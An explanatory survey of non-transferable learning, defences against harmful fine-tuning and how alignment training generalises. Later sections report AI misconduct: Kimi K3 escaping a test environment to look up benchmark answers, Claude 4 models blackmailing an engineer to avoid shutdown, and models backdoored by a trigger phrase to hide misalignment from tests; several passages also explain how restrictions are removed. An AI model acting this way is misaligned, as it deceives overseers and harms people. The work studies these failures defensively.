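Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. Each alteration is small but chosen against the model, whereas a new scanner or a new hospital changes the data without regard to the model and may change them a lot. The usual way to obtain adversarial robustness is to train on the worst alteration within a set size ε:

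minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested whether adversarially robust models are a better starting point for new tasks than standard ones. They froze each network's features and trained a new classifier on them for each of 12 datasets. The robust features gave higher accuracy on all 12, although the difference was negligible on three. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, from 60.1% to 81.2%. When they retrained the whole network instead, the gain never exceeded about three points.

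Robust models transferred well despite being less accurate on ImageNet. For one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. The best ε, the limit on the size of perturbations in training, was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that tasks with fine visual distinctions need a small ε because a model trained to ignore larger changes also ignores the details it needs.

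A robust starting point may matter most when there are few labels. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports that with very few training images per class, transfer from a robust ImageNet model gave better results on both clean and attacked images than robust training from scratch.

Because the new classifier in all these experiments learned from labelled target data, the results show that robust features are easy to reuse, but not that a robust model will keep working without retraining when its data change. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can make a model less robust to such changes, because it can increase the model's reliance on misleading features.

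Suppose a digit's shape has the value 1 or −1 and its colour the value 3 or −3, and an attacker can change each by up to 1. The attacker can erase the shape, but the colour keeps at least two thirds of its strength. A model trained against this attacker learns to rely on colour, and fails in a domain where the link between colour and label reverses. Moayeri and colleagues found that when attacks limit the change to each feature separately, as here, such training increases reliance on the misleading feature only if that feature is larger in scale than the reliable one. They found the effect more generally for attacks that limit the total change. If the misleading correlation persists in the test domain, relying on it can improve adversarial robustness.

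Taori and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst frame in short stretches of video whose frames look alike to a person. On one of their two video datasets, adversarially robust models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5. They lost less accuracy between frames than expected, but their initial accuracy was so much lower that ordinary models still did better on the worst frames.

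### Restricted models on slightly changed data

Target-specified non-transferable learning (NTL) is not meant to affect third-party domains. In *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, Hong and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained models on MNIST with MNIST-M as the blocked domain. Their third-party domains included SVHN, SYN-D and MNIST with added Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

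| Test images | Ordinary training | NTL | CUTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (source) | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| MNIST, noise 0.5 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 9.1 |
| MNIST, noise 1.0 | 72.1 | 29.9 | 9.1 |
| MNIST, noise 2.0 | 33.4 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| SVHN | 37.9 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| SYN-D | 35.3 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| MNIST-M (blocked) | 69.2 | 17.2 | 9.9 |

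The restrictions do no visible harm on clean digits or at the lowest noise level. At a noise level of 0.5, the ordinary model loses only 3.5 points, but relative robustness is −29.5 points for NTL and −86.5 for CUTI. An owner who tested only on clean MNIST and MNIST-M would conclude that both restrictions had succeeded and might even prefer CUTI.

Hong and colleagues studied how the models fail, using CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the blocked domain. They measured confidence by the model's largest raw output before conversion to probabilities. As they added noise to source images, this value fell for the ordinary model and rose for NTL and CUTI. The restricted models also gave every image in the blocked domain the same label, and tended to give that label to slightly noisy source images. CUTI's constant 9.1% on noisy digits looks like the same behaviour.

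Their explanation is that the restricted models' trained weights sit in an extremely sharp minimum of the loss on the source and a relatively flat one on the target. Flat minima tend to go with good generalisation, so Hong and colleagues conclude that the learned failure on the target generalises better than the learned ability to classify the source, and that the models therefore fail on images that differ even slightly from the source.

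This explanation fits the results, but the sharpness may partly reflect the scale of the model's raw outputs. When these are very large, a small change in the weights can change the loss a lot, whatever made the outputs large. A simpler explanation would also account for much of the evidence. The training data contain clean digits to classify and cluttered ones to fail on, with nothing in between, so the loss does not determine where the boundary between the two should lie. Noise resembles clutter more than it resembles a blank background, so the model may fail on noisy digits as well.

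Generalisation methods usually do less harm when they fail, because users still get roughly what ordinary training (ERM) would have given. In the comparisons by Dong and colleagues with several source domains, no specialised method fell more than six points below ERM on average. Confidence can also suffer, as it did for CMRF on HAC, where accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's but confidence was a little worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.79 against 0.81). Permitted users of a restricted model can get far worse results, and they can't tell from the model's confidence.

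### Training for consistent answers

Hong and colleagues propose a repair that the owner applies before release. It adds a term to the restriction loss,

λ · max over p of the average KL(f(p(x)), f(x)),

where x is a source image, p is one of a set of perturbations such as noise, speckle or blur, and λ is a weight. At each step the owner finds the perturbation that changes the model's predictions most, and trains the model to answer as it does on the unaltered image. The term rewards consistency and not correctness, which is reasonable here because the model is already accurate on its source.

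They tested the repair on CUTI. With CIFAR-10 as the source, it lowered source accuracy from 84.3% to 83.6% and left accuracy on the blocked domain at about 10%. On VisDA, which pairs computer-rendered objects with photographs, source accuracy rose from 93.3% to 95.4% and blocked accuracy fell from 10.3% to 7.0%. The cost in accuracy therefore seems small, though training takes longer because the owner has to evaluate several altered versions of each batch. The main comparison does not give accuracy on perturbed source images, so the benefit to permitted users is an inference from the loss. (The original purpose of the repair was to make the block harder to remove.)

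It also widens what the restriction permits. Every perturbation in the set becomes a change that the model should tolerate, whoever supplies the images.

### A hospital replaces its scanner

Suppose a hospital licenses a model for its own scans, and the model's owner uses source-only NTL to make it fail on scans from anywhere else. The hospital later buys a new scanner that produces sharper images with different contrast. The patients, diseases and licence are the same, but the images now come from a domain the model was not trained on.

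The source-only version of H-NTL treats blurred and sharpened source images as domains to block. A sharper image from the new scanner may therefore resemble the examples on which the model was trained to fail. The consistency repair instead treats blur as a change to tolerate. The same blurred scan cannot be both permitted and blocked, so the owner has to choose one for each kind of change.

The owner cannot make that decision well from old scans alone. If an unlicensed hospital nearby has the same new scanner and similar patients, its images may be indistinguishable from the licensed hospital's. A model that receives only the image must then treat both hospitals alike. A model's accuracy in a domain is the probability that an image and its label are a pair the model gets right. Its accuracy can therefore differ between two domains by no more than the largest difference in the probability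 of any set of image-label pairs. For a model to be 90% accurate at one hospital and 10% accurate at the other, some set of pairs must be at least 80 percentage points more probable at the first. Markings that identify the hospital could create such a difference, but the model would have to learn to rely on them and ignore the scanner.

Detecting unusual inputs does not solve the problem. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested a detector on radar images. The detector flagged most images in one dataset as outliers although the classifiers remained accurate on them, and flagged fewer in another dataset where accuracy was lower. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), classifiers' ability to detect unusual inputs improved with their accuracy up to the level of an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.2% on ImageNet), but declined among more accurate models. Even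 a perfect detector would show only that the scans had changed, not who had made them.

The hospital also needs to notice the failure. A low-confidence alarm might work with an ordinary model, but it would probably not go off with a restricted one whose outputs grow larger on unfamiliar images. The hospital would do better to watch for unusually large outputs or a sudden run of identical diagnoses.

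The owner cannot distinguish drift from unauthorised use with the old scans alone. The hospital could send a sample of labelled scans from the new machine, and the owner could retrain the model with both scanners as permitted sources. This works for a planned replacement, but a software update that changes the images overnight would leave the hospital without a reliable model until the owner responds. Retraining also would not stop the unlicensed hospital with the same scanner from using the model.

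Alternatively, the hospital's software could add a credential to every scan, such as the secret patch described earlier. However, the models Wang and colleagues trained fail even on most patched images that look unlike the source, so a model trained their way would probably fail on the new scanner's images with or without the patch. To make permission depend on who holds the patch rather than on what the images look like, the owner would have to train the model to accept patched scans of widely varying appearance and reject unpatched ones.

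If the model runs on the owner's servers, an ordinary login achieves the same as a patch with no risk to the diagnoses. A patch is worth considering only when the hospital holds the weights, but a thief who copies the weights may also copy the patch.

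## Whether a restriction survives further training

A hospital that holds a restricted model's weights, or a thief who copies them, can train the model further. How well the block holds depends on the data they have. Someone with source data can continue training on the domain where the model already works. Someone with unlabelled target data can use source-free adaptation, and someone with labelled target data can use ordinary supervised training on the domain the owner meant to block.

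Target accuracy after further training means little without two comparisons. Comparing the restricted model with an unrestricted model given the same training measures how much accuracy the restriction removes. A network trained from scratch on the same data sets the limit on what any restriction could remove, because anyone can discard a restricted model and start again. *SOPHON* uses both comparisons. If the restricted model ends up no more accurate than the network trained from scratch, the restriction has succeeded. If its accuracy falls between those of the other two, the attacker has partly succeeded.

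### NTLBench after further training

In NTLBench, Hong and colleagues put five restricted models through 15 kinds of further training. The domains were CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the network was VGG-13, and the attacker had a tenth of the training data. An ordinary model scores 65.7% on the target domain in this setup. For each kind of data, the table gives the highest target accuracy in per cent, with the source accuracy from the same run in brackets.

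| Method | Before | Source data, ordinary fine-tuning | Source data, purpose-built method | Unlabelled target data | Labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 (83.9) | 10.0 (84.2) | 44.3 (81.7) | 52.8 (71.5) | 37.8 (23.9) |
| CUTI | 10.7 (85.1) | 10.9 (85.3) | 61.0 (81.3) | 63.8 (76.1) | 15.9 (13.3) |
| H-NTL | 9.9 (87.2) | 16.2 (87.8) | 63.7 (86.3) | 42.1 (85.0) | 53.3 (84.7) |
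| SOPHON | 24.8 (69.5) | 38.1 (82.2) | 60.1 (83.8) | 56.7 (64.8) | 72.9 (68.0) |
| CUPI | 11.3 (86.0) | 11.4 (85.3) | 60.6 (83.1) | 43.6 (82.4) | 58.4 (51.9) |

Ordinary fine-tuning on source data left three of the five restrictions almost unchanged. This is unsurprising, because the models already classify the source well and the training loss does not involve the target. Wang and colleagues had likewise found in 2021 that six methods for removing watermarks did not work on NTL models. But Hong, Shen and Liu later designed a method to undo restrictions with source data. It raised target accuracy to between 60% and 64% in four of the five models and lowered source accuracy by at most four points. The earlier tests were therefore weak evidence that a restriction would last.

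Wang and colleagues argued that NTL's wrong answers are hard to train away because they depend on features private to the target, which correlate little with the features used for the main task. Their argument concerned watermarks, but it is also a reason to expect source-free adaptation to be ineffective. Another reason is that methods such as SHOT rely on most target images starting near the right class, whereas a restricted model's initial accuracy on the target is about chance.

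In NTLBench this expectation held for some combinations of restriction and adaptation method and failed for others. SHOT left CUPI at 11.3%, but at least one adaptation method raised each of the five models above 40% target accuracy. CUTI went from 10.7% to 63.8%, close to the ordinary model's 65.7%, although the training used no target labels. Much of the information about which images belong together probably survived in the restricted model, as similar information did in the text models that Zeng and Lu could unlock with a secret key.

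The last column of the table understates the danger from labelled data. CUTI reached only 15.9% with labelled target images, compared with 63.8% with unlabelled ones. Someone with labels can ignore them, so the true figure for this setting must be at least 63.8%. The fine-tuning runs had gone wrong. In half of the 20 runs with labelled target data, source accuracy ended below 35%, and one run left CUTI at about 10% or less in both domains. Two of the adaptation methods had the same effect on NTL and CUTI.

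An owner may welcome such a collapse because it leaves a thief with a useless model. But training that fails under one set of conditions might still succeed under others.

NTLBench's main results also lack figures for an unrestricted model and a new network, each trained on the same labelled images. SOPHON's 72.9% is higher than the ordinary model's 65.7%, but the ordinary model had no training on the target. The last column therefore shows that the restrictions were removed, but not how much the original training still helped.

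### Simulating the attack during training

SOPHON has the highest accuracy in the table after further training, although it is the only one of the five methods designed to withstand fine-tuning on the target. It starts from a finished model and alternates between two kinds of update. In the first, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on target data for 50 steps, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size, and adds up the copy's losses on other target data after each step. The defender then changes the original weights in the direction that makes the fine-tuned copies worse. Computing this direction exactly would require differentiating through all 50 steps, so SOPHON uses an approximation that needs less computation. The second kind of update is ordinary training on source data, which repairs any damage to performance on the permitted task. The default is 800 rounds.

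Maximising the usual classification loss makes this process unstable because the updates get larger as the model gets worse. If p is the probability the model gives the true class, the gradient of that loss with respect to the class's raw score has size 1 − p, which rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.1. SOPHON instead minimises −log(1 − p), whose gradient has size p, so the updates shrink as the model approaches failure.

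An alternative loss pushes the predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes. It needs no target labels, but it suppresses every classification task on the target images. The version that uses labels can be more selective. For photographs of faces, it could stop a model from learning to predict race but still let it learn to predict gender.

In SOPHON's main test, the permitted task was ImageNette, ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet, and the blocked task was CIFAR-10. The defence lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the protected model scored between 10.4% and 15.2%, depending on which layers were trained and whether the last layer was reinitialised. A network trained from scratch scored 62.7%, the original model up to 85.1% and an NTL model up to 86.7%. By this measure, NTL removed none of the benefit of pretraining,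 while SOPHON made the model a much worse starting point than random initialisation. The resistance lasted for all 20 epochs, or 5,000 steps, a hundred times as many as the defender had used in each simulation.

The type of network is unlikely to explain all of the large gap from NTLBench's 72.9%, since SOPHON's own worst result across six architectures was 18.0%, for a VGG network. One likely cause is incomplete training. In NTLBench, SOPHON had a source accuracy of only 69.5% before any attack, and ordinary fine-tuning on source data raised it by 13 points, which suggests that training had not converged. Hong and colleagues themselves note that the method needs an extremely high number of training epochs. The domain pairs also differ. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share their classes, whereas ImageNette and CIFAR-10 do not, which may make it easier for a model to stay accurate on one and fail on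 the other.

SOPHON's results for image generation also suggest that the defence delays learning of the restricted task rather than blocking it permanently. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 and protected against generating faces had an error of 0.990 on faces before fine-tuning, 0.892 after five epochs, 0.750 after 15 and 0.705 after 20. A model trained from scratch reached 0.479 in the same time, so the defence had made the protected model a poor starting point. However, the protected model's error was still falling when the experiment ended.

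### Pruning, and a score over amounts of data

*Non-transferable Pruning* alternates between adjusting a network's weights to reduce a restriction loss and removing many of them by driving them to zero, up to 99% by default. The aim is to keep only what the source task needs, leaving little for another task to reuse.

The restriction loss has the usual terms for high source accuracy and low target accuracy, plus a term that makes the target classes harder to separate by their features. Even if a model gets every target answer wrong, fine-tuning is easy when its features still separate the classes. The extra term is the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes, and training makes this ratio small. If one class has features 0 and 1 and the other has 10 and 11, the ratio is 10/2 = 5. If both classes have features 0 and 1, it is 0.

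A ratio of zero does not guarantee that the classes are mixed. Suppose one class has features −1 and 1 and the other has −3 and 3. Both classes average 0, so the ratio is 0, but distance from zero separates them completely. *Non-transferable Pruning* proves that some network minimises the ratio and makes the two classes indistinguishable, but not whether training finds that network or one that produces features like those in the example.

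It also contributes a way of scoring restrictions. Accuracy after fine-tuning depends on how many target images the attacker has, so the score covers a range of amounts. It is the area between two curves of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of target images, one for the fine-tuned model and one for a network trained from scratch. If the fine-tuned model leads by 20 points throughout the range from 100 to 10,000 images, the area is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 with base-10 logarithms. A negative score means that the pretrained model is on balance a worse starting point than random weights.

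NTL and CUTI had positive scores on all 20 ordered pairs of digit sets, averaging 1.04 and 1.27, so an attacker still gained a clear advantage by starting from their models. Pruning had negative scores on 16 pairs and averaged −0.40, although the paper's headline average is −0.54. Of the other four pairs, two had scores close to zero, while SVHN to synthetic digits and the reverse scored 0.51 and 0.50. The paper attributes the weak protection on these last two pairs to the similarity of the two sets.

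The results on one pair, MNIST to USPS, also show that a test under a single set of conditions can be misleading. With 10% of the target data, the accuracy of the fine-tuned CUTI model ranged from 7% to 96%, depending on the learning rate and on whether the whole network or only its last layer was trained. The pruned model's accuracy ranged from 13% to 32%.

Protection was weaker on photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette and pruned to restrict transfer to ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds, reached 43.7% accuracy on the breeds, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on them directly. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 68.7% and 83.3%. The method is also sensitive to settings such as the amount of pruning and the weights of the loss terms.

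### Keeping part of the training secret

SOPHON and non-transferable pruning both need data from the domain they are meant to block. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, tried to make a language model hard to fine-tune for any task, without knowing the task in advance. They begin with a short warm-up and find the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. Once this selection is stable, they train only those weights and leave the other 30% at their random starting values. They then release all the weights but keep the list of trained ones, the mask, private. Someone without the mask will normally fine-tune everything, including the untrained weights.

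Their theory assumes that the loss is nearly flat in the directions of the trained weights and curves upwards in those of the untrained weights. They conclude that a small step of fine-tuning without the mask raises the loss. This does not follow from the assumption alone, because the untrained weights are usually not at their best values. The loss therefore has a slope in their directions, and for small steps slope matters more than curvature. If the slope and curvature both equal 1, a downhill step of 0.01 changes the loss by −0.01 + 0.00005. The theorem also concerns the pretraining loss. A rise in that loss would mean that the model forgets some of its general knowledge, which is different from failing to learn the new task.

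The experimental evidence is better, though the effect is partial. Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, TinyLlama's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 79.4% after ordinary pretraining and from 50.7% to 63.8% after masked pretraining, so the mask removed just over half of the gain. On SST-2, where the model decides whether a film review is positive, accuracy after fine-tuning was 83.1% without the mask method and 76.0% with it, so more than three quarters of the gain remained. Users who had the mask and trained only the weights it covers did at least as well as those without it.

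The models were also small and briefly trained. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 164 million tokens (pieces of text). Before fine-tuning, it scored close to chance on many of the tasks, with or without the mask. The claim that masked pretraining preserves a model's abilities has had little testing, because these models had few abilities to lose.

Like the secret patch in a hospital's scans, a private mask protects the owner only while it stays secret.

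### When can a model be slow to learn one task and quick to learn another?

Another approach, called immunisation, leaves the harmful task learnable but makes learning it slow. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, worked out when this is possible in a simple case. In that case, an attacker trains a linear classifier on the features of a frozen linear feature extractor, using gradient descent on a squared-error loss.

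The loss surface is then a bowl. Its condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. In a round bowl, with κ = 1, gradient descent goes straight to the bottom. In a long, narrow bowl, the step must be small enough for the steep direction, so progress in the shallow direction is slow. With a suitable step size, each step multiplies the squared distance from the best classifier by at most 1 − 1/κ.

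The curvatures come from the matrix θᵀKθ, where θ is the feature map and K = XᵀX (which Zheng and colleagues call the covariance) summarises how the inputs X vary. The defender chooses one θ for both tasks. Compared with the raw inputs, an immunised model must have a much larger condition number on the harmful task and no larger a condition number on the benign task. It must also perform well on the benign task.

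In two dimensions, let the benign covariance be diag(4, 1) and the harmful one diag(1, 4), where diag lists the entries on the diagonal and all others are zero. On the raw inputs, κ is 4 for both tasks. Now let the feature map be diag(1, 2), which doubles the second coordinate. This multiplies the second curvature by 4:

- Benign task: diag(4, 1) becomes diag(4, 4), so κ = 1.
- Harmful task: diag(1, 4) becomes diag(1, 16), so κ = 16.

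The benign task now takes one step. For the harmful task, the bound guarantees a 99% reduction in squared distance only after 72 steps, compared with 17 on the raw inputs.

If the two covariances are identical, θᵀKθ is the same matrix for both tasks, so no feature map can slow training on one without slowing it on the other. Zheng and colleagues show that the difficulty remains when the covariances differ in size but their main directions line up in the same order. Suppose the harmful covariance is diag(9, 1) and the benign one is still diag(4, 1). Doubling the first coordinate raises the harmful condition number from 9 to 36 and the benign one from 4 to 16.

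This kind of restriction is therefore difficult when the domains are similar, which is when adaptation is easy. The pruning results for SVHN and synthetic digits fit the same pattern, although pruning works differently.

The labels do not appear in θᵀKθ, so a defender using this framework cannot block one task on a set of images while permitting another on the same images. SOPHON's version with labels is meant to do this. Two domains can also have the same covariance K without being similar, since reversing the sign of every input leaves K unchanged.

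Zheng and colleagues train the feature map with two penalties, one that raises the harmful condition number and one that lowers the benign one. They score the result by dividing the change in the harmful condition number by the change in the benign one, which gives (16/4)/(1/4) = 16 in the example above. Their method scored 356 on house-price data. On 90 pairs of tasks made from MNIST digits, it averaged 70 and succeeded on every pair, whereas directly optimising the difference between the two condition numbers failed on 32 of them.

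The theory no longer applies to deep networks, and the effects were smaller. With ImageNet as the benign task and recognising car models as the harmful one, ResNet-18 scored 3.5 and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. A vision transformer did better, scoring 34.5 while its ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. All these tests used linear classifiers on frozen features, so they don't show what happens when an attacker retrains the whole network.

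Even in the linear case, immunisation only delays learning of the harmful task. As long as θ is invertible, which is the condition for fully preserving benign performance, the best classifier for the harmful task is also as good as it was before immunisation.

### Plateaus and the limits of slowing

A large condition number does not guarantee even a delay. In the bowl with curvatures 1 and 16, if the starting point differs from the best classifier only in the steep direction, one step of the usual size, 1/16 of the gradient, reaches the bottom. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) explains that the earlier guarantee is an upper bound on the remaining distance, so learning can be fast even if the bound shrinks slowly. The paper also derives lower bounds on the remaining loss. These bounds depend on the condition number and the size of the gradients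 during training, so a defender should also place the model on a plateau, where the gradient of the harmful loss is small.

A small gradient could also mean that the model has almost finished learning the harmful task. If the loss surface is bowl-shaped, the harmful loss exceeds its minimum by at most the squared gradient divided by twice the smallest curvature. With a gradient of size 0.1 and a smallest curvature of 1, that gap is at most 0.005, so the defence would have failed. With a smallest curvature of 0.001, the gap can be as large as 5. A defender therefore has reason to want both a plateau and a large condition number.

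Their method, BECON, adds both to the safety training of a language model. To create the plateau, it penalises how much one short step of harmful training would reduce the harmful loss. If the gradient has size 2 and the step has length 0.01, that reduction is about 0.02. Computing the condition number exactly is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and uses the largest and smallest gradients among the groups as stand-ins for the largest and smallest curvatures. The two aims partly conflict, since one term enlarges a group's gradient while the other keeps the overall gradient small. Both can succeed if the groups' gradients largely cancel out.

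Nguyen and colleagues first tested a service in which the provider runs the fine-tuning on a customer's data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, most of them mathematics problems and a fifth of them harmful. A moderation model then checked the replies to malicious requests, and the harmful score is the percentage of replies it flagged.

| Safety training | Harmful score after fine-tuning | Accuracy on the mathematics problems (%) |
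|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| With condition-number term | 20.1 | 15.0 |
| With plateau term | 10.4 | 15.1 |
| With both (BECON) | 3.7 | 15.4 |

The plateau term accounted for most of the effect. Relative to the starting score, the condition-number term helped more when combined with the plateau term than when used alone. This is fairly good evidence against relying on the condition number alone, although BECON estimates it only crudely and a more accurate estimate might do better.

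The second test gave the attacker the weights and only harmful examples. BECON's harmful score was 1.0 after five epochs, 27.5 after 20 and 52.5 after 100. Two earlier defences, TAR and RepNoise, ended at about 55, though RepNoise's score at 20 epochs was lower than BECON's, at 15.7. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". A defended language model also has to remain useful and trainable on harmless data. With BECON, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on ARC, a set of science questions, and by 3.7 points on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense predictions, but rose by 3.6 points on TruthfulQA.

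Defences that slow further training have a weakness that a better method of slowing it would not remove. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training against a broad class of these defences, using resources that grow only linearly with model size. The class includes their own method, SpecDef, which held up well against ordinary fine-tuning, and they recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) similarly suggests that immunising an image generator may stop only the form of fine-tuning that the defender anticipated.

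## Wanted and unwanted transfer in language models

Defences against harmful fine-tuning limit what people can teach a language model, but its developer also wants some of its training to carry over as widely as possible. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has faced both problems in one family of models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse by people who download the weights.

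The escape was a failure of conduct. A model that respects limits in conversation should also respect them when it works alone on a computer, so safe conduct has to generalise to settings not covered in training. But the ability to attack software should remain unavailable, even to someone who trains the model further.

### Harmful fine-tuning as a transfer problem

Hong and colleagues conclude that all existing methods of non-transferable learning (NTL) can be used to defend against harmful fine-tuning, by treating safety training data as the source domain and harmful data as the target domain.

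This seems too optimistic. Their general formulation assumes that source and target have the same set of labels. Of the 11 methods in their overview, ten work on images, and only two allow the labels to differ.

A 3 has the same correct label in MNIST and SVHN, so any other label from a restricted model is an error. A request for a phishing email has no single correct response, because the attacker wants a convincing email and the defender wants the model to give the refusal it learned in safety training. The alignment data may pair this request with a refusal, while the attacker's data pair it with an email. The two "domains" then have identical inputs and differ only in the wanted output, which is concept shift. NTL pushes apart the features of images from two domains, but this is impossible for two sets of requests that are the same.

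The boundary between the domains is also unclear, since a medical student and an attacker may ask the same question. In a study described below, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a block on dangerous biology had damaged a model's general knowledge. They left virology and medical genetics out of the general test because these subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous ones.

Source-only NTL blocks everything except the source domain, so it does not require a definition of the harmful domain. But a general-purpose language model is valuable largely because it can handle requests nobody anticipated.

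### Four conditions for a defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Rosati and colleagues, sets out what a defence should achieve against an attacker who can fine-tune a model but can't afford to train one from scratch. It has four conditions:

- Resistance: training on harmful data does not raise the model's harmfulness above a threshold that the defender sets. Under strong resistance this holds however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, crossing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
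- Stability: the defended model does about as well as the original on harmless tasks, and is no easier to trick into harmful answers.
- Generalisation: the defence works against harmful examples that the defender did not use to build it. These may be new examples of the same kind of harm (in-domain) or of another kind (cross-domain).
- Trainability: users can fine-tune the model on harmless tasks in about as many steps as the original would need.

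Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from fine-tuning attacks. Rosati and colleagues include it because honest users would otherwise have a reason to undo the defence.

Methods that only slow harmful training, such as BECON, aim for weak resistance.

The generalisation condition makes restriction partly a domain-generalisation problem. The defender has examples from only some harmful domains, but the block must also work on the others. A failure to learn has to generalise, rather than an accurate classifier, but the defender still has to infer from a few domains what the rest have in common.

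This is harder than ordinary domain generalisation in one respect, because an attacker can search for a domain where the defence fails. The worst case therefore matters more than the average, but the theoretical guarantees treat new domains as random draws or tolerate failure on a small share of them.

The block must generalise far enough, but not too far. In the experiments on images, unlearning one set of sketches hardly affected another, while a block on cluttered digits also affected noisy ones. Similarly, in a language model, a block on one kind of fraud could leave other kinds available, and a block on bioweapons could also remove knowledge of ordinary virology.

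Rosati and colleagues recommend testing whether a defence generalises by building it without one category of harm, such as animal abuse, and then attacking it with that category. This is a version of leave-one-domain-out validation. In a harder test, the defence is built with toxic text and attacked with harmful questions and answers. They consider it an open question how much cross-domain generalisation is realistic.

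### Does safe conduct carry over?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of wanted transfer in Anthropic's models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the tests they acted on their own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had not adequately covered such situations, so the models fell back on behaviour learned in pretraining, perhaps from science fiction about AI.

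They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Near-copies of the tests in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Near-copies in which it also reasons about its values (about 30 million) | 3 |
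| The same kind of data (85 million) | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million) | about 1 |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19 |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the best near-copies and used about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though in the advice conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The advice-trained model also misbehaved least on the overall measure in a separate, broader audit, where training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour.

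This is a clear reason not to judge alignment by tests that resemble the training data. As with domain contamination in image benchmarks, a good score on such tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other settings. Kutasov and colleagues add that training on near-copies of the tests makes misalignment harder to detect but does little to reduce it.

It is less clear that the advice data worked because they were unlike the tests. Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this revision the advice data did worse than unrevised near-copies of the tests. A fairer comparison would have revised the near-copies in the same way. The results do show that the content of the answers matters a great deal, and that good answers about one kind of situation can improve behaviour in another.

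Other kinds of training also carried over. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations made test results improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools. These descriptions vary a feature of the setting that should not affect how the model behaves, so they seem to work like data augmentation for images.

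A model's safe behaviour may also depend on something as superficial as its name. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as the model partly leaving its safety-trained character.

Anthropic researchers report mixed results on how well alignment training generalises. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer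 conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues targeted one well-defined failure at a time and optimised on several benchmarks for it at once, which is similar to training on several source domains. Shaping a model's character is a broader aim and can fail in many more situations.

### When narrow training changes conduct everywhere

Bad behaviour can generalise too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

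The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was as insecure as before, so the model must have been responding to the apparent intention behind it.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its answers to unrelated questions were often misaligned when the trigger was present and almost never when it was absent, so tests without the phrase would probably miss the problem. This is similar to NTL with a secret patch, except that the trigger phrase controls the model's behaviour instead of its accuracy.

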